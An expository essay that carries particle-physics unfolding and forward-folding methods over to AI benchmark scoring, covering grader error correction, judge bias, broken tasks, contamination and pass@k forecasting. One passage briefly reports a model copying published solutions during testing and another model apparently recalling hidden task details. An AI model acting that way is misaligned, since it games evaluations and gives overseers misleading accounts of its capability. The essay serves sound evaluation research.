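The bias matters most when physicists attach error bars. The usual error bars reflect only how much the estimate would vary between repeated experiments, and regularization makes that variation small. By a formula Kuusela gives, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time if the bias is as large as the standard error, and only 48% of the time if it is twice as large. No one can measure the bias directly without knowing the true histogram. Choudalakis adds that the bias is typically largest where events are scarce, which is where physicists searching for new physics would most want to look.

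The result therefore depends heavily on when the method stops or how large δ is. Kuusela lists eight ways to choose the stopping point or δ from the data, but says that physicists have limited experience of which works best. He also warns against accepting the software's default, such as four steps in the widely used package RooUnfold.

An analyst can even regularize without noticing. In Kuusela's 40-bin simulation, inverting a response matrix estimated from a limited number of simulated events gave better results than inverting the exact one. Random errors in the estimated matrix had reduced the condition number from about 10¹⁷ to a few thousand.

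A more transparent option is to use a few wide bins and no penalty. Zech prefers this for any result that others will use in calculations. But the response of a wide bin depends on how the events are spread within it, so R again depends on the simulated theory, and Kuusela shows that this also causes a bias. Zech's remedy is to unfold the data roughly, then rebuild R from the result.

### Newer unfolding methods

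Machine learning has removed the need for bins. *OmniFold* (Andreassen, Komiske and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method. The method starts with simulated events, each with a true and a recorded version. A neural network learns to tell the simulated records from the real ones, and its output estimates how much more common each kind of record is in the real data. OmniFold weights the simulated events to match. A second network turns these weights into ones that depend only on the events' true properties, and the cycle repeats. With binned data, this is mathematically the same as the iterative method above. *Generative unfolding* instead trains a network to produce plausible true events for each recorded one. Its results depend on the simulation used for training, according to *Analysis-ready Generative Unfolding* (2025), which extends the approach to background and missed events.

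The main gain is that physicists can unfold more quantities together. *A Practical Guide to Unbinned Unfolding* (Canelli, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) reviews eleven OmniFold analyses, one of which covered 24 quantities at once. Most stopped after about five rounds because of the detectors' limited resolution, though physicists preferred 20 to 40 in a study for the T2K neutrino experiment.

These methods cannot restore lost information either. Andreassen and colleagues say that OmniFold cannot improve the result where the data do not constrain it. *Machine Learning-based Unfolding for Cross Section Measurements* (2025) notes that existing machine-learning methods all assumed an accurate detector simulation, and proposes a version that allows for uncertainty about it. In simulated tests, Andreassen and colleagues found that OmniFold performed about as well as the iterative method or better.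 But the T2K study, *Machine Learning-Assisted Unfolding for Neutrino Cross-section Measurements with the OmniFold Technique* (2025), found no strict improvement in fit over a conventional method, and suggests that its limited public dataset was partly responsible.

In 2026, Gasperini and colleagues treated unfolding as an optimization problem over whole numbers. They searched for the histogram z that minimises ‖Rz − n‖² + λ‖Dz‖², where the first term measures the mismatch with the data and the second measures curvature. They used both a conventional program and a hybrid solver that uses a quantum processor. On four artificial distributions with 12 bins each, both versions came closer to the truth than matrix inversion, the iterative method or a method that suppresses poorly measured patterns. However, the test was easy because the team built each response matrix from the same distribution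 that produced the data, which guaranteed that the simulation was correct. They also did not repeat the test over many artificial experiments.

### The bottom-line test

Physicists often test theories against unfolded data, and they can check whether this is safe by seeing if they reach the same conclusion with folding. Robert Cousins calls this the *bottom-line test*. *Should unfolded histograms be used to test hypotheses?* applies it to a deliberately simple case with two hypotheses. In the first, the true distribution falls off exponentially, and the second adds a small, broad bump at high values. Each simulated experiment has about 1,000 events in ten bins, and the detector blurs each value by half a bin width.

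Cousins, May and Sun compared the two hypotheses using the recorded counts and using the unfolded counts. They unfolded the counts by plain inversion and, separately, by four steps of the iterative method. For each approach, they calculated how often the test would reject the exponential hypothesis when it was true and keep it when it was false.

The difference was modest, and most of it came, unexpectedly, from how the software estimated uncertainties. Plain inversion loses no information, so it should have given the same verdicts as the recorded counts. It did not, because the software estimated the uncertainties from those counts. This made inversion's test of fit identical to the older squared-difference statistic from the last section, which works less well than the Poisson likelihood. Stopping the iterative method early seemed to do little further harm.

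Cousins, May and Sun caution that no general conclusion follows from one simple example. Their software also started the iterative method from the presumed true distribution, so the test could not measure the harm from a poor starting guess. They left the bias from regularization, potentially the more important problem, for later work. Even so, they recommend "extreme caution" when comparing unfolded data with theories.

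In the same year, Zech tested for that bias more directly by simulating 100 experiments of 5,000 events each, with a peak whose true width was 0.08. Fitting the recorded data directly gave an average width of 0.0806. Fitting histograms unfolded with a smoothing penalty gave 0.0848, about 6% too wide. That error is roughly as large as the statistical error of a single experiment, so one experiment would not reveal it. Unfolding into eight wide bins with no penalty gave 0.0797, with errors about 50% larger than those of the direct fit. A sharp peak is a hard case because a smoothing penalty tends to flatten it. Zech expects much less trouble with smooth distributions, but wide bins lose little information there, so the penalty is unnecessary.

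### What unfolding is good for

Unfolding remains standard in particle physics, partly for practical reasons. In *The Landscape of Unfolding with Machine Learning*, Huetsch, Mariño Villadamigo and colleagues (2024) point out that folding requires the data and the detector simulation, which people outside an experiment rarely have. Canelli and colleagues add that rerunning the full simulation for every new theory is impractical, especially for theories that appear years after the measurement. Publishing a response matrix, as Koch proposes, would answer much of this objection.

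Folding is less helpful for comparing experiments. Two detectors with different blurring will record different histograms of the same process. Physicists can fold one theory through both detectors, but they can't compare the histograms directly to see whether they agree. They can compare unfolded results directly, within the limits of the bias from unfolding.

Physicists also use unfolded data in later analyses, such as combining measurements from many experiments to work out how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum. Unfolding lets people explore data without a theory to test. Zech advises against using regularized results to estimate parameters, but considers them a good picture of the true distribution, usually closer to it than wide bins are, and good enough to rule out a badly wrong theory. Zech recommends publishing both the regularized results, for viewing, and the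 wide-bin results, for calculations.

### When folding runs into trouble

Choudalakis recommends folding but cautions that different theories may need different response matrices, as in Koch's mock experiment. For example, the decay products of a new particle with a different spin would hit different parts of the detector, which might blur them by different amounts. Unfolding uses the same kind of matrix, so it has the same problem to some degree. The objection is therefore more a reason to build the matrix carefully than a reason to avoid folding.

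*Interaction-model dependence in calorimetric energy reconstruction methods due to non-linear material effects* (2026) describes such biases in response matrices for neutrino experiments. It says that adding dimensions to the matrix can resolve them, much as Koch advises. Another remedy, which Choudalakis also favours, is to model the response to each particle or jet separately and combine the results into the whole event. The paper warns that results in this form are harder to communicate to theorists.

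Folding also requires a model of the true distribution, and much of its stability comes from that model. If a theory fixes the ratio of low-energy to high-energy particles at two to one, the record (78, 57) gives a best-fit total of 150, with a standard error of about 13. This fit does not estimate the difference between the two bins, which the detector nearly erased. If physicists instead let both true bins vary freely, the best fit is again (180, −30), the same result as inverting the matrix.

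This becomes a weakness when the model is wrong in a way the detector can't show. Suppose the true mix is reversed, with 50 low-energy and 100 high-energy particles. The expected record is (65, 70). A fit that assumes the two-to-one ratio would still return (100, 50) from those counts, with the same small standard error, and the p-value would be 0.39, too high to reject the model. An unfolded estimate would at least have had an error bar wide enough to include the true mix.

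Particle physicists can often accept this risk because, as Zech says, they usually design an experiment to test a theory they already have. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of how a system's success rates should be distributed over tasks, so they have to choose a family of distributions. A wrong choice may fit the recorded scores as well as the right one.

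## Measuring how a benchmark turns success into a score

Physicists get most of a detector's response matrix from simulation. Simulating a benchmark would require predicting how AI systems behave, so evaluators have to measure the benchmark's response piece by piece. The grader is the easiest piece to measure because, although no one can supply an AI system of known capability, people can give the grader answers known to be right or wrong and count how many pass. Researchers have measured most of the other pieces too, usually to repair a benchmark or to put error bars on its scores. They don't combine their results into a response matrix; that step is an analogy with the physics method.

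### Chance between attempts

Suppose a system attempts a task t times with success rate p, and the grader makes no mistakes. If the attempts are independent, the number of passes s follows the binomial distribution,

P(s | p) = C(t, s) pˢ (1 − p)^(t−s),

where C(t, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the t attempts pass. These probabilities form one column of a response matrix whose true bins are success rates and whose recorded bins are numbers of passes. With four attempts, a system that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four and the same chance of passing none.

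Evaluators can calculate this part of the response, but they must check that the attempts are independent. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked AI models to grade the same answers three times and found that the online service had answered 99.8% of the repeat requests with a stored copy of its first reply. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent.

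Scores vary a good deal between repeated runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output most repeatable. If each run covers all 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies an average within-task variance p(1 − p) of about 0.11, out of a maximum of 0.25.

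### Grader errors in both directions

Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A system with success rate p gives correct answers a share p of the time and wrong ones the rest of the time, so its recorded pass rate is

q = 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p.

Because this relationship is linear, it also holds for averages over tasks. A system that succeeds 40% of the time scores 44%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86.5%. The two kinds of error cancel at a success rate of two thirds, so the score is too high below that rate and too low above it.

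In general, if a is the share of correct answers that pass and b the share of wrong answers that pass, then q = b + (a − b)p. Solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It assumes that a is larger than b, meaning that the grader does better than random guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). A recorded 44% becomes (0.44 − 0.10)/0.85, or 40%.

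Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also write the correction as the inverse of a two-by-two table of the grader's probabilities. This is unfolding by matrix inversion, so it can give the same kind of impossible answer. For a recorded pass rate of 8%, the corrected success rate is −0.02/0.85, or −2.4%. A folded fit is limited to success rates between 0 and 1, which all correspond to pass rates of at least 10%, so its estimate of the success rate is zero.

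The folded fit also shows whether the observed number of passes is surprising. If the fit predicts 10 passes in 100 attempts, getting 8 is within ordinary chance variation. If it predicts 100 passes in 1,000 attempts, 80 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time, so a result that low suggests that the grader passes fewer wrong answers than the evaluator assumed.

For repeated attempts, q takes the place of p in the binomial formula. With four attempts and this grader, the response is:

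| Passes out of 4 | Success rate 0 | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65.6% | 5.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 22.5% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 37.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 27.5% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 7.6% | 81.5% |

Grader errors inflate a measure that needs one pass in four attempts, because the grader passes at least one attempt on about 34% of impossible tasks. They deflate a measure that needs all four, because the grader passes all four attempts by a system that never fails only 81% of the time.

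The table assumes that the grader's errors are independent across attempts. If instead faulty tests accept every wrong answer on one task in ten, the average error rate is the same, but the model passes 10% of impossible tasks on all four attempts and never passes the other 90%.

### How certain the correction is

Evaluators estimate a and b from a calibration sample, a set of graded answers that people have also checked. Errors in these estimates carry over into p. By the formula above, a small error in q shifts p by 1/(a − b) times as much. An error in b shifts it by (1 − p)/(a − b) times as much, and an error in a by p/(a − b) times as much. Squaring and adding these gives the variance that Lee and colleagues use:

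Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + p² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a − b)²,

where n is the number of answers in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration sample.

With 500 test answers and a calibration sample of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the correction changes a recorded 44% to 40%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The uncorrected score has a standard error of 2.2 points but is centered on the wrong value. Unlimited test answers would reduce the corrected score's standard error only to 2.4 points, because the calibration sample stays the same size. About four fifths of the remaining variance comes from b, so the evaluator would gain most by checking more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest of the sample.

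They tested their method on simulated data with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, using 1,000 test answers and 200 checked ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. They also tried it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven AI judges they assessed there was accurate enough to beat averaging the human votes.

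Some evaluators use simulation instead of a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On pairs that people had checked, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then repeated the correction for these errors 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and new error rates drawn from the range consistent with these counts. This method is much the same as Koch's use of toy matrices.

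A folded fit can instead treat a and b as unknowns and include the calibration counts in the likelihood, so the test results also help to estimate the grader's error rates. Suppose the grader passes 40 of 500 test answers and 10 of the 100 wrong answers in the calibration sample. The best fit then has p = 0 and b = 50/600, or 8.3%, compared with 10% from the calibration sample alone.

### One error rate, one mix of answers

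An average error rate is right only for the mix of answers it was measured on. Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct answers, 5% of short wrong answers and 20% of long wrong ones. A calibration sample with twice as many short wrong answers as long ones gives b = 10%. A system that writes only long answers and succeeds 20% of the time will score 35%, which the correction with b = 10% turns into 29% instead of 20%. Koch's mock experiment had the same problem with average efficiencies. The remedy in both cases is to use separate true bins, here for short and long answers, each with its own error rates.

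Length seems to affect grading in practice. Anand had nine AI judges score replies from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, using questions from three public benchmarks and a fourth set chosen to separate systems well. On the public benchmarks, the correlation between length and score within a question was 0.21 to 0.25. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since longer replies can be more complete. On the fourth set, whose questions explicitly limit format and length, the correlation was practically zero.

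The type of task can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human marks for physics work. The correlation between them was above 0.6 for structured questions and above 0.83 for plots, but near zero for 55 scripts of essays. Showing the models marked examples brought their average essay mark close to the human average but did not improve how they ranked the essays, so an evaluator who compared only averages would have thought the marking worked. The models also marked structured questions less accurately when they received a false solution as the reference answer.

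A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. One AI judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma (a − b = 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but widened the interval for the difference to more than 100 points. At a − b = 0.09, the correction multiplies errors by about eleven.

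Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from human-checked answers by the system under test and uses the AI judge mainly to reduce random error. In biology it put the right model ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues show that this method is biased if the share of correct answers differs between the checked sample and the test. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as a and b stay the same, but in Fiedler's example they did not.

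Fiedler recommends estimating a − b for each system and checking whether the systems differ. Like Koch's comparison of matrices, this check can reveal a problem but not rule one out. In mathematics, the estimates were compatible with no difference between the models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically equal. Evaluators should also compare a and b separately. A grader could have a = 0.95 and b = 0.10 for one system and a = 0.90 and b = 0.05 for another, so that a − b is 0.85 for both. If both systems succeed 40% of the time, their expected scores are 44% and 39%.

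This assumes that the human checkers are correct. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, all three human markers agreed on 77% of the school and textbook questions. Where checkers disagree or make mistakes, a and b measure agreement with the checkers, which can differ from correctness.

### Why more tasks do not remove a judge's bias

If a judge gives one system 0.3 points too many on every task, the average over 3,000 tasks is as wrong as the average over 30. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational measurement, gives the general rule. Anand uses it to split each score into parts that depend on the system (s), the task or item (i), the judge (j), their combinations, and chance. When all the systems face the same items and judges, the error variance that matters for comparing them is

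σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ),

where nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The first term reflects systems being good at different items, and the second reflects judges favouring different systems. The third covers a judge's reaction to one system's answer on one item, and the last is chance. More items shrink every term except the second, which only more judges can reduce.

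Anand measured how much this affects the reliability of scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from consistent differences between systems, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. With a single judge, no number of questions could raise reliability above 0.60 when estimated from the full panel of nine judges, or above 0.798 when estimated from the six current models among them. Seventeen published improvements on MT-Bench were all smaller than the difference that one judge could reliably detect with the benchmark's 80 questions. That result is somewhat pessimistic, because it uses the full panel, which includes a deliberately weak judge, and a more generic scoring guide than MT-Bench's own.

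Asking judges to pick the better of two replies, instead of to give a score, raised the limit to 0.986, though with only 11 systems. It also introduced an order bias. A system won 8.6 points more often when its reply came first, so evaluators who use this format need to run every comparison in both orders.

With only one run per item, each combination of system, item and judge has a single score, so the last two terms of the formula cannot be separated. If that score is oddly low, the judge may consistently dislike that answer or may have given a low mark by chance, and only a second run can show which. Pass-or-fail attempts have the same problem, which is why the invented systems A and B from the first section look identical after one attempt per task.

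Adding judges reduces only the biases that differ between them. If every judge favours long replies, they will agree with one another and still be wrong. In a test on news summaries, Anand raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96 by adding judges and items, but the correlation with expert rankings rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. A larger panel of AI judges therefore cannot replace a sample checked by humans.

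### Broken tasks

Many programming benchmarks grade solutions with hidden software tests. SWE-bench Verified and its successor SWE-Bench Pro take these tests from the code change that fixed the original problem, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. In one task, a web form crashes when someone enters a very large date. The test requires the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0", a detail missing from the task description.

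Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI judges to look for overly strict tests and flagged a task only when both judges found a problem. Among tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

These counts are also recorded rates, so the Rogan–Gladen formula applies to them. It barely changes the estimate for SWE-bench Verified, giving about 22.5%. For SWE-Bench Pro, the judges caught only 78% of the known strict tasks. If the false-alarm rate is again 4%, the formula raises the estimate from 35% to about 42%, but the actual false-alarm rate for SWE-Bench Pro is unknown. The detection and false-alarm rates also come from clear cases, so neither corrected estimate is very reliable.

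Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the strict requirements in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 failed solutions from 30 leading systems, of which 61% passed. Looser tests also let some wrong answers through, so they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed too. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed solutions that were correct.

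Expert audits found similar problems. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the easier tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 27.4%, and human reviewers found 34.1%.

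Other tests are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu describe a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that had originally passed. The evaluation group METR set a higher standard by asking four maintainers of three software projects to review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. Maintainers judge more than whether code works, so this is a false-pass rate only if "success" means code that a project would accept. An evaluator has to define success before measuring a and b.

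Repeated attempts do not average out the error from a broken task. Suppose a system has a success rate of 0.9 on every task, but the tests for one task in ten reject all correct answers. The system scores 81%, and a tenth of the tasks appear impossible for it. A response matrix needs a separate true bin for such tasks, in which even a success rate of 1 leads to no passes. Repairing or dropping them is simpler, though dropping tasks changes the benchmark's coverage.

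In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and removed 89. When they corrected a task description, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text. Finally, they gave the grader the known solution to every task, which always passed, and an empty answer, which always failed. This check resembles a test beam in that the inputs are known, but it doesn't show how the grader treats other correct solutions. The best system they tested solved 99.4% of the revised set. OpenAI had reported a best score of 80.3% on the original, but the systems differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the repairs alone.

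### Crashes and time limits

Some attempts fail because of faults in the testing setup. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the grader could run out of memory or time because it ran a project's entire test suite instead of the relevant part. Dan and colleagues fixed this for 253 tasks. In another task, the grader skipped a test because software was missing, then counted the skipped test as a failure.

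The computer's resources also affect the score. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on command-line tasks. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, agents scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the most resources than with the fewest. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures, while increasing them further let agents solve problems they could not solve before.

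A time or memory limit that stops a sound solution from finishing reduces the benchmark's efficiency, while a more generous one can change the system under test, because a system includes its computing budget. The Terminal-Bench team set the limits for version 4.0 by running the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing settings that did not affect the results. An earlier revision, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, fixed 28 of 89 tasks, some because the limits were too tight. After those fixes, at least one system had solved every task. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes regular audits of such benchmarks and notes that tasks that rely on live online services can change in difficulty after an audit.

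If crashes happen at random and count as failures, they multiply the pass rate by the efficiency. At 95% efficiency, the 44% from the grader example becomes 41.8%, and correcting only for the grader gives 37% instead of 40%. It is better to record "no result" as a third outcome besides pass and fail. Evaluators can do this because, unlike physicists, they know about every attempt that left no result. But they can't simply leave those attempts out of the average, because correct solutions may take longer to run than wrong ones, and time limits would then remove more of them.

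### Lucky guesses and remembered answers

A system that guesses at random on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time. If it can solve the question with probability k and guesses otherwise, its pass rate is 0.25 + 0.75k, so a score of 40% suggests that it can solve only 20% of the questions. This is the grader formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25. But a real system that can't solve a question may rule out two options and do better than chance, or favor a plausible wrong one and do worse. Evaluators can measure how the options affect the score by asking the same questions without options, or by shuffling the options between repeated attempts.

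Contamination, where a system has seen a task or its solution during training, is harder to measure because developers usually keep their training data private. OpenAI had one AI model question three others, in up to 15 turns per task, to see what they remembered about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some task descriptions. This proves exposure but does not show how many extra tasks the models passed because of it.

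Better evidence comes from tasks that a system would be very unlikely to pass without inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't name, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. Such tasks could serve as a control region, like the bins physicists choose because they contain mostly background. A few of the 31 passes may still have been good guesses.

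Rewritten tasks give another estimate, if the new version is equally hard and the system has not seen it. Song, Yan and colleagues (*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, 2026) used a less direct method on 100 multiple-choice questions. They deleted and reworded parts of each question, added irrelevant material, and combined several damaged versions. Many models did better with these combined versions than with the full question. The researchers suggest that the fragments triggered memories of the original, but seeing several rewordings might also have helped the models understand the question.

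Systems can also look up a solution during the test. In the work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a leading model copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. With the website blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so copying accounted for about a third of those passes. Discarding all 351 would have overcorrected by a wide margin. Dan and colleagues also describe a similar experiment elsewhere, in which blocking leaks turned 186 passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. The 15 give a rough idea of how many results change between runs by chance.

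Koch's advice to add background to the prediction rather than subtract it from the data makes sense here too. Remembered tasks can have their own column in the response matrix, with a high pass rate whatever the system's real ability. The number of these tasks has to vary by system, since developers train on different data.

### Weak prompts and small budgets

A model can also fail because its prompt, tools or computing budget is inadequate. Such a failure counts as lost efficiency if the claim is about the underlying model, but it is not an error if the claim is about the whole system, including its setup.

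The loss can be large. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt setups each. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between systems came from different setups of the same model, so the setup mattered slightly more than the model. On the questions chosen to separate systems, the setup made no measurable difference. An efficiency measured on one benchmark may therefore not apply to another.

Evaluators can measure this loss by running the same tasks with several prompts and a range of budgets. If a model passes 50% of tasks with the standard setup and 60% with the best one, the standard setup has an average efficiency of 83%. A smaller budget may leave most tasks unaffected and make a few impossible, so the evaluator needs to estimate the loss for each type of task instead of multiplying every success rate by 0.83. If results level off as the budget grows, increasing it further will probably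 not help much, though a different prompt or tool still might.

### Putting the pieces together

For one kind of answer, a simple version of the whole response is

P(pass) = ε[b + (a − b)(h + (1 − h)p)],

where ε is the share of attempts that yield a result and h is the probability of getting the answer from memory or by luck. Suppose a system's real success rate is 30%, with h = 0.1 and ε = 0.95, and the grader is the one from the earlier example. Memory and luck raise the rate of correct answers to 37%, grader errors raise the pass rate to 41%, and crashes lower it to 39%. With no crashes and nothing remembered, a system with a real success rate of 35% would have the same score. The score alone can't separate these explanations, so each part of the response needs its own measurement.

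For repeated attempts, faults that vary randomly between attempts can go into this formula, and the result replaces p in the binomial. Faults that persist across attempts at the same task, such as broken tests and memorized solutions, need separate columns.

Measuring the response separately for different kinds of answers is difficult because it takes so many measurements. An evaluator who splits the response by two types of task, two answer lengths and three systems has 12 combinations. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers for each, people would have to check 2,400 answers, and a strong system may not produce 100 wrong answers for each combination. The evaluator would have to merge combinations whose error rates seem similar, as physicists do with their bins, which could hide differences that the samples were too small to show.

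## Fitting a distribution of success rates to pass/fail counts

Once evaluators have measured a benchmark's response, they can choose a family of distributions for the success rates and fit it to the recorded passes by forward-folding. AI researchers already do this to forecast how often a system will succeed if it gets many attempts. The main example is *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which follows the same steps but doesn't use the term forward-folding.

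Suppose a system attempts each of 200 programming tasks four times, and the grader makes no mistakes. It fails 98 of the tasks every time, passes 44 once, 28 twice, 19 three times and 11 all four times. That makes 201 passes in 800 attempts, or a score of 25%.

### Folding a distribution through the binomial

The simplest hypothesis is that the system has the same success rate on every task. The best-fitting rate is then 25.1%, and the binomial formula gives the predictions in the third column below.

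| Passes out of 4 | Recorded tasks | One shared success rate | Beta(0.5, 1.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98 | 62.9 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 44 | 84.4 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 28 | 42.5 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 19 | 9.5 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.8 | 10.9 |

The shared rate predicts far too few tasks with very few or very many passes. The goodness-of-fit statistic that physicists use is about 90. If every task had the same success rate, it would exceed 8 only about one time in twenty, so the tasks must differ in difficulty for this system.

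A common way to describe the differences is the *beta distribution*, whose density at success rate p is

g(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability equal to one. The mean success rate is α/(α + β). If α is below 1, the density rises steeply as the success rate approaches zero, so many tasks are nearly impossible for the system. If α and β are both large, most tasks have a success rate close to the mean.

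Folding this distribution means averaging the binomial probabilities over it:

P(s) = ∫ C(t, s) pˢ (1 − p)^(t−s) g(p) dp = C(t, s) B(α + s, β + t − s) / B(α, β).

The integral can be solved exactly because multiplying the beta density by the binomial factor only adds s to one of its exponents and t − s to the other. The result is the *beta-binomial distribution*. The likelihood is the product of P(s) over all the tasks, and a computer searches for the α and β that maximize it. With an imperfect grader, the computer has to do the integral numerically.

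In the example, the best fit is very close to α = 0.5 and β = 1.5. The predicted share of tasks with no passes is then (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5 × 4.5)/(2 × 3 × 4 × 5), or 49.2%, which is 98.4 tasks. The other predictions are just as close to the example's counts, and the goodness-of-fit statistic falls to about 0.01. Real counts would scatter more than these invented ones.

According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), differences between tasks account for 1/(α + β + 1) of the variance in a single attempt's result. In this fit, that share is one third, and the other two thirds comes from chance within tasks.

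### From four attempts to a hundred

Evaluators can estimate pass@k, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, without assuming any distribution as long as k is no larger than t. For a task with s passes in t attempts, Milletarì and Kundu give the standard estimate as

1 − C(t − s, k) / C(t, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one pass. Averaged over the 200 tasks, this gives 38% for pass@2 and 51% for pass@4. It is undefined beyond four attempts, because no group of five exists.

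Milletarì and Kundu point out that a task with no passes does not necessarily have a success rate of zero. With a success rate of 10%, for example, a system fails four times in a row about two thirds of the time. Using each task's raw pass rate, s/t, as its true success rate and calculating 1 − (1 − s/t)^k gives 51% for pass@100, because it treats the 98 tasks without a pass as impossible. This method is also wrong within the range of the data, giving 43% for pass@4 when the system solved 51% of the tasks in four attempts.

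Under the beta distribution, the chance that a random task fails k times is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), so

pass@k = 1 − [β(β + 1)…(β + k − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + k − 1)].

For Beta(0.5, 1.5), pass@100 is 89%.

The same fit gives forecasts for individual tasks. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a beta distribution to the pass counts of 57 mathematics problems, then updates it for each problem. A problem with s passes in t attempts has the updated distribution Beta(α + s, β + t − s). In the programming example, a task with no passes has the distribution Beta(0.5, 5.5). Its expected success rate is 8%, and the system has a 78% chance of solving it within 100 further attempts.

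These forecasts count a task as solved if any attempt is right. In practice, someone also has to recognise the right answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) studies this separate problem.

### Why the hardest tasks control the forecast

On several benchmarks, researchers had found that average success improves with repeated attempts according to a *power law*. The negative logarithm of pass@k fell in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. This quantity is almost equal to the share of unsolved tasks when that share is small. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because the chance of failing all k attempts at a single task is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law. When they tested Pythia, a family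 of small language models, on 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law.

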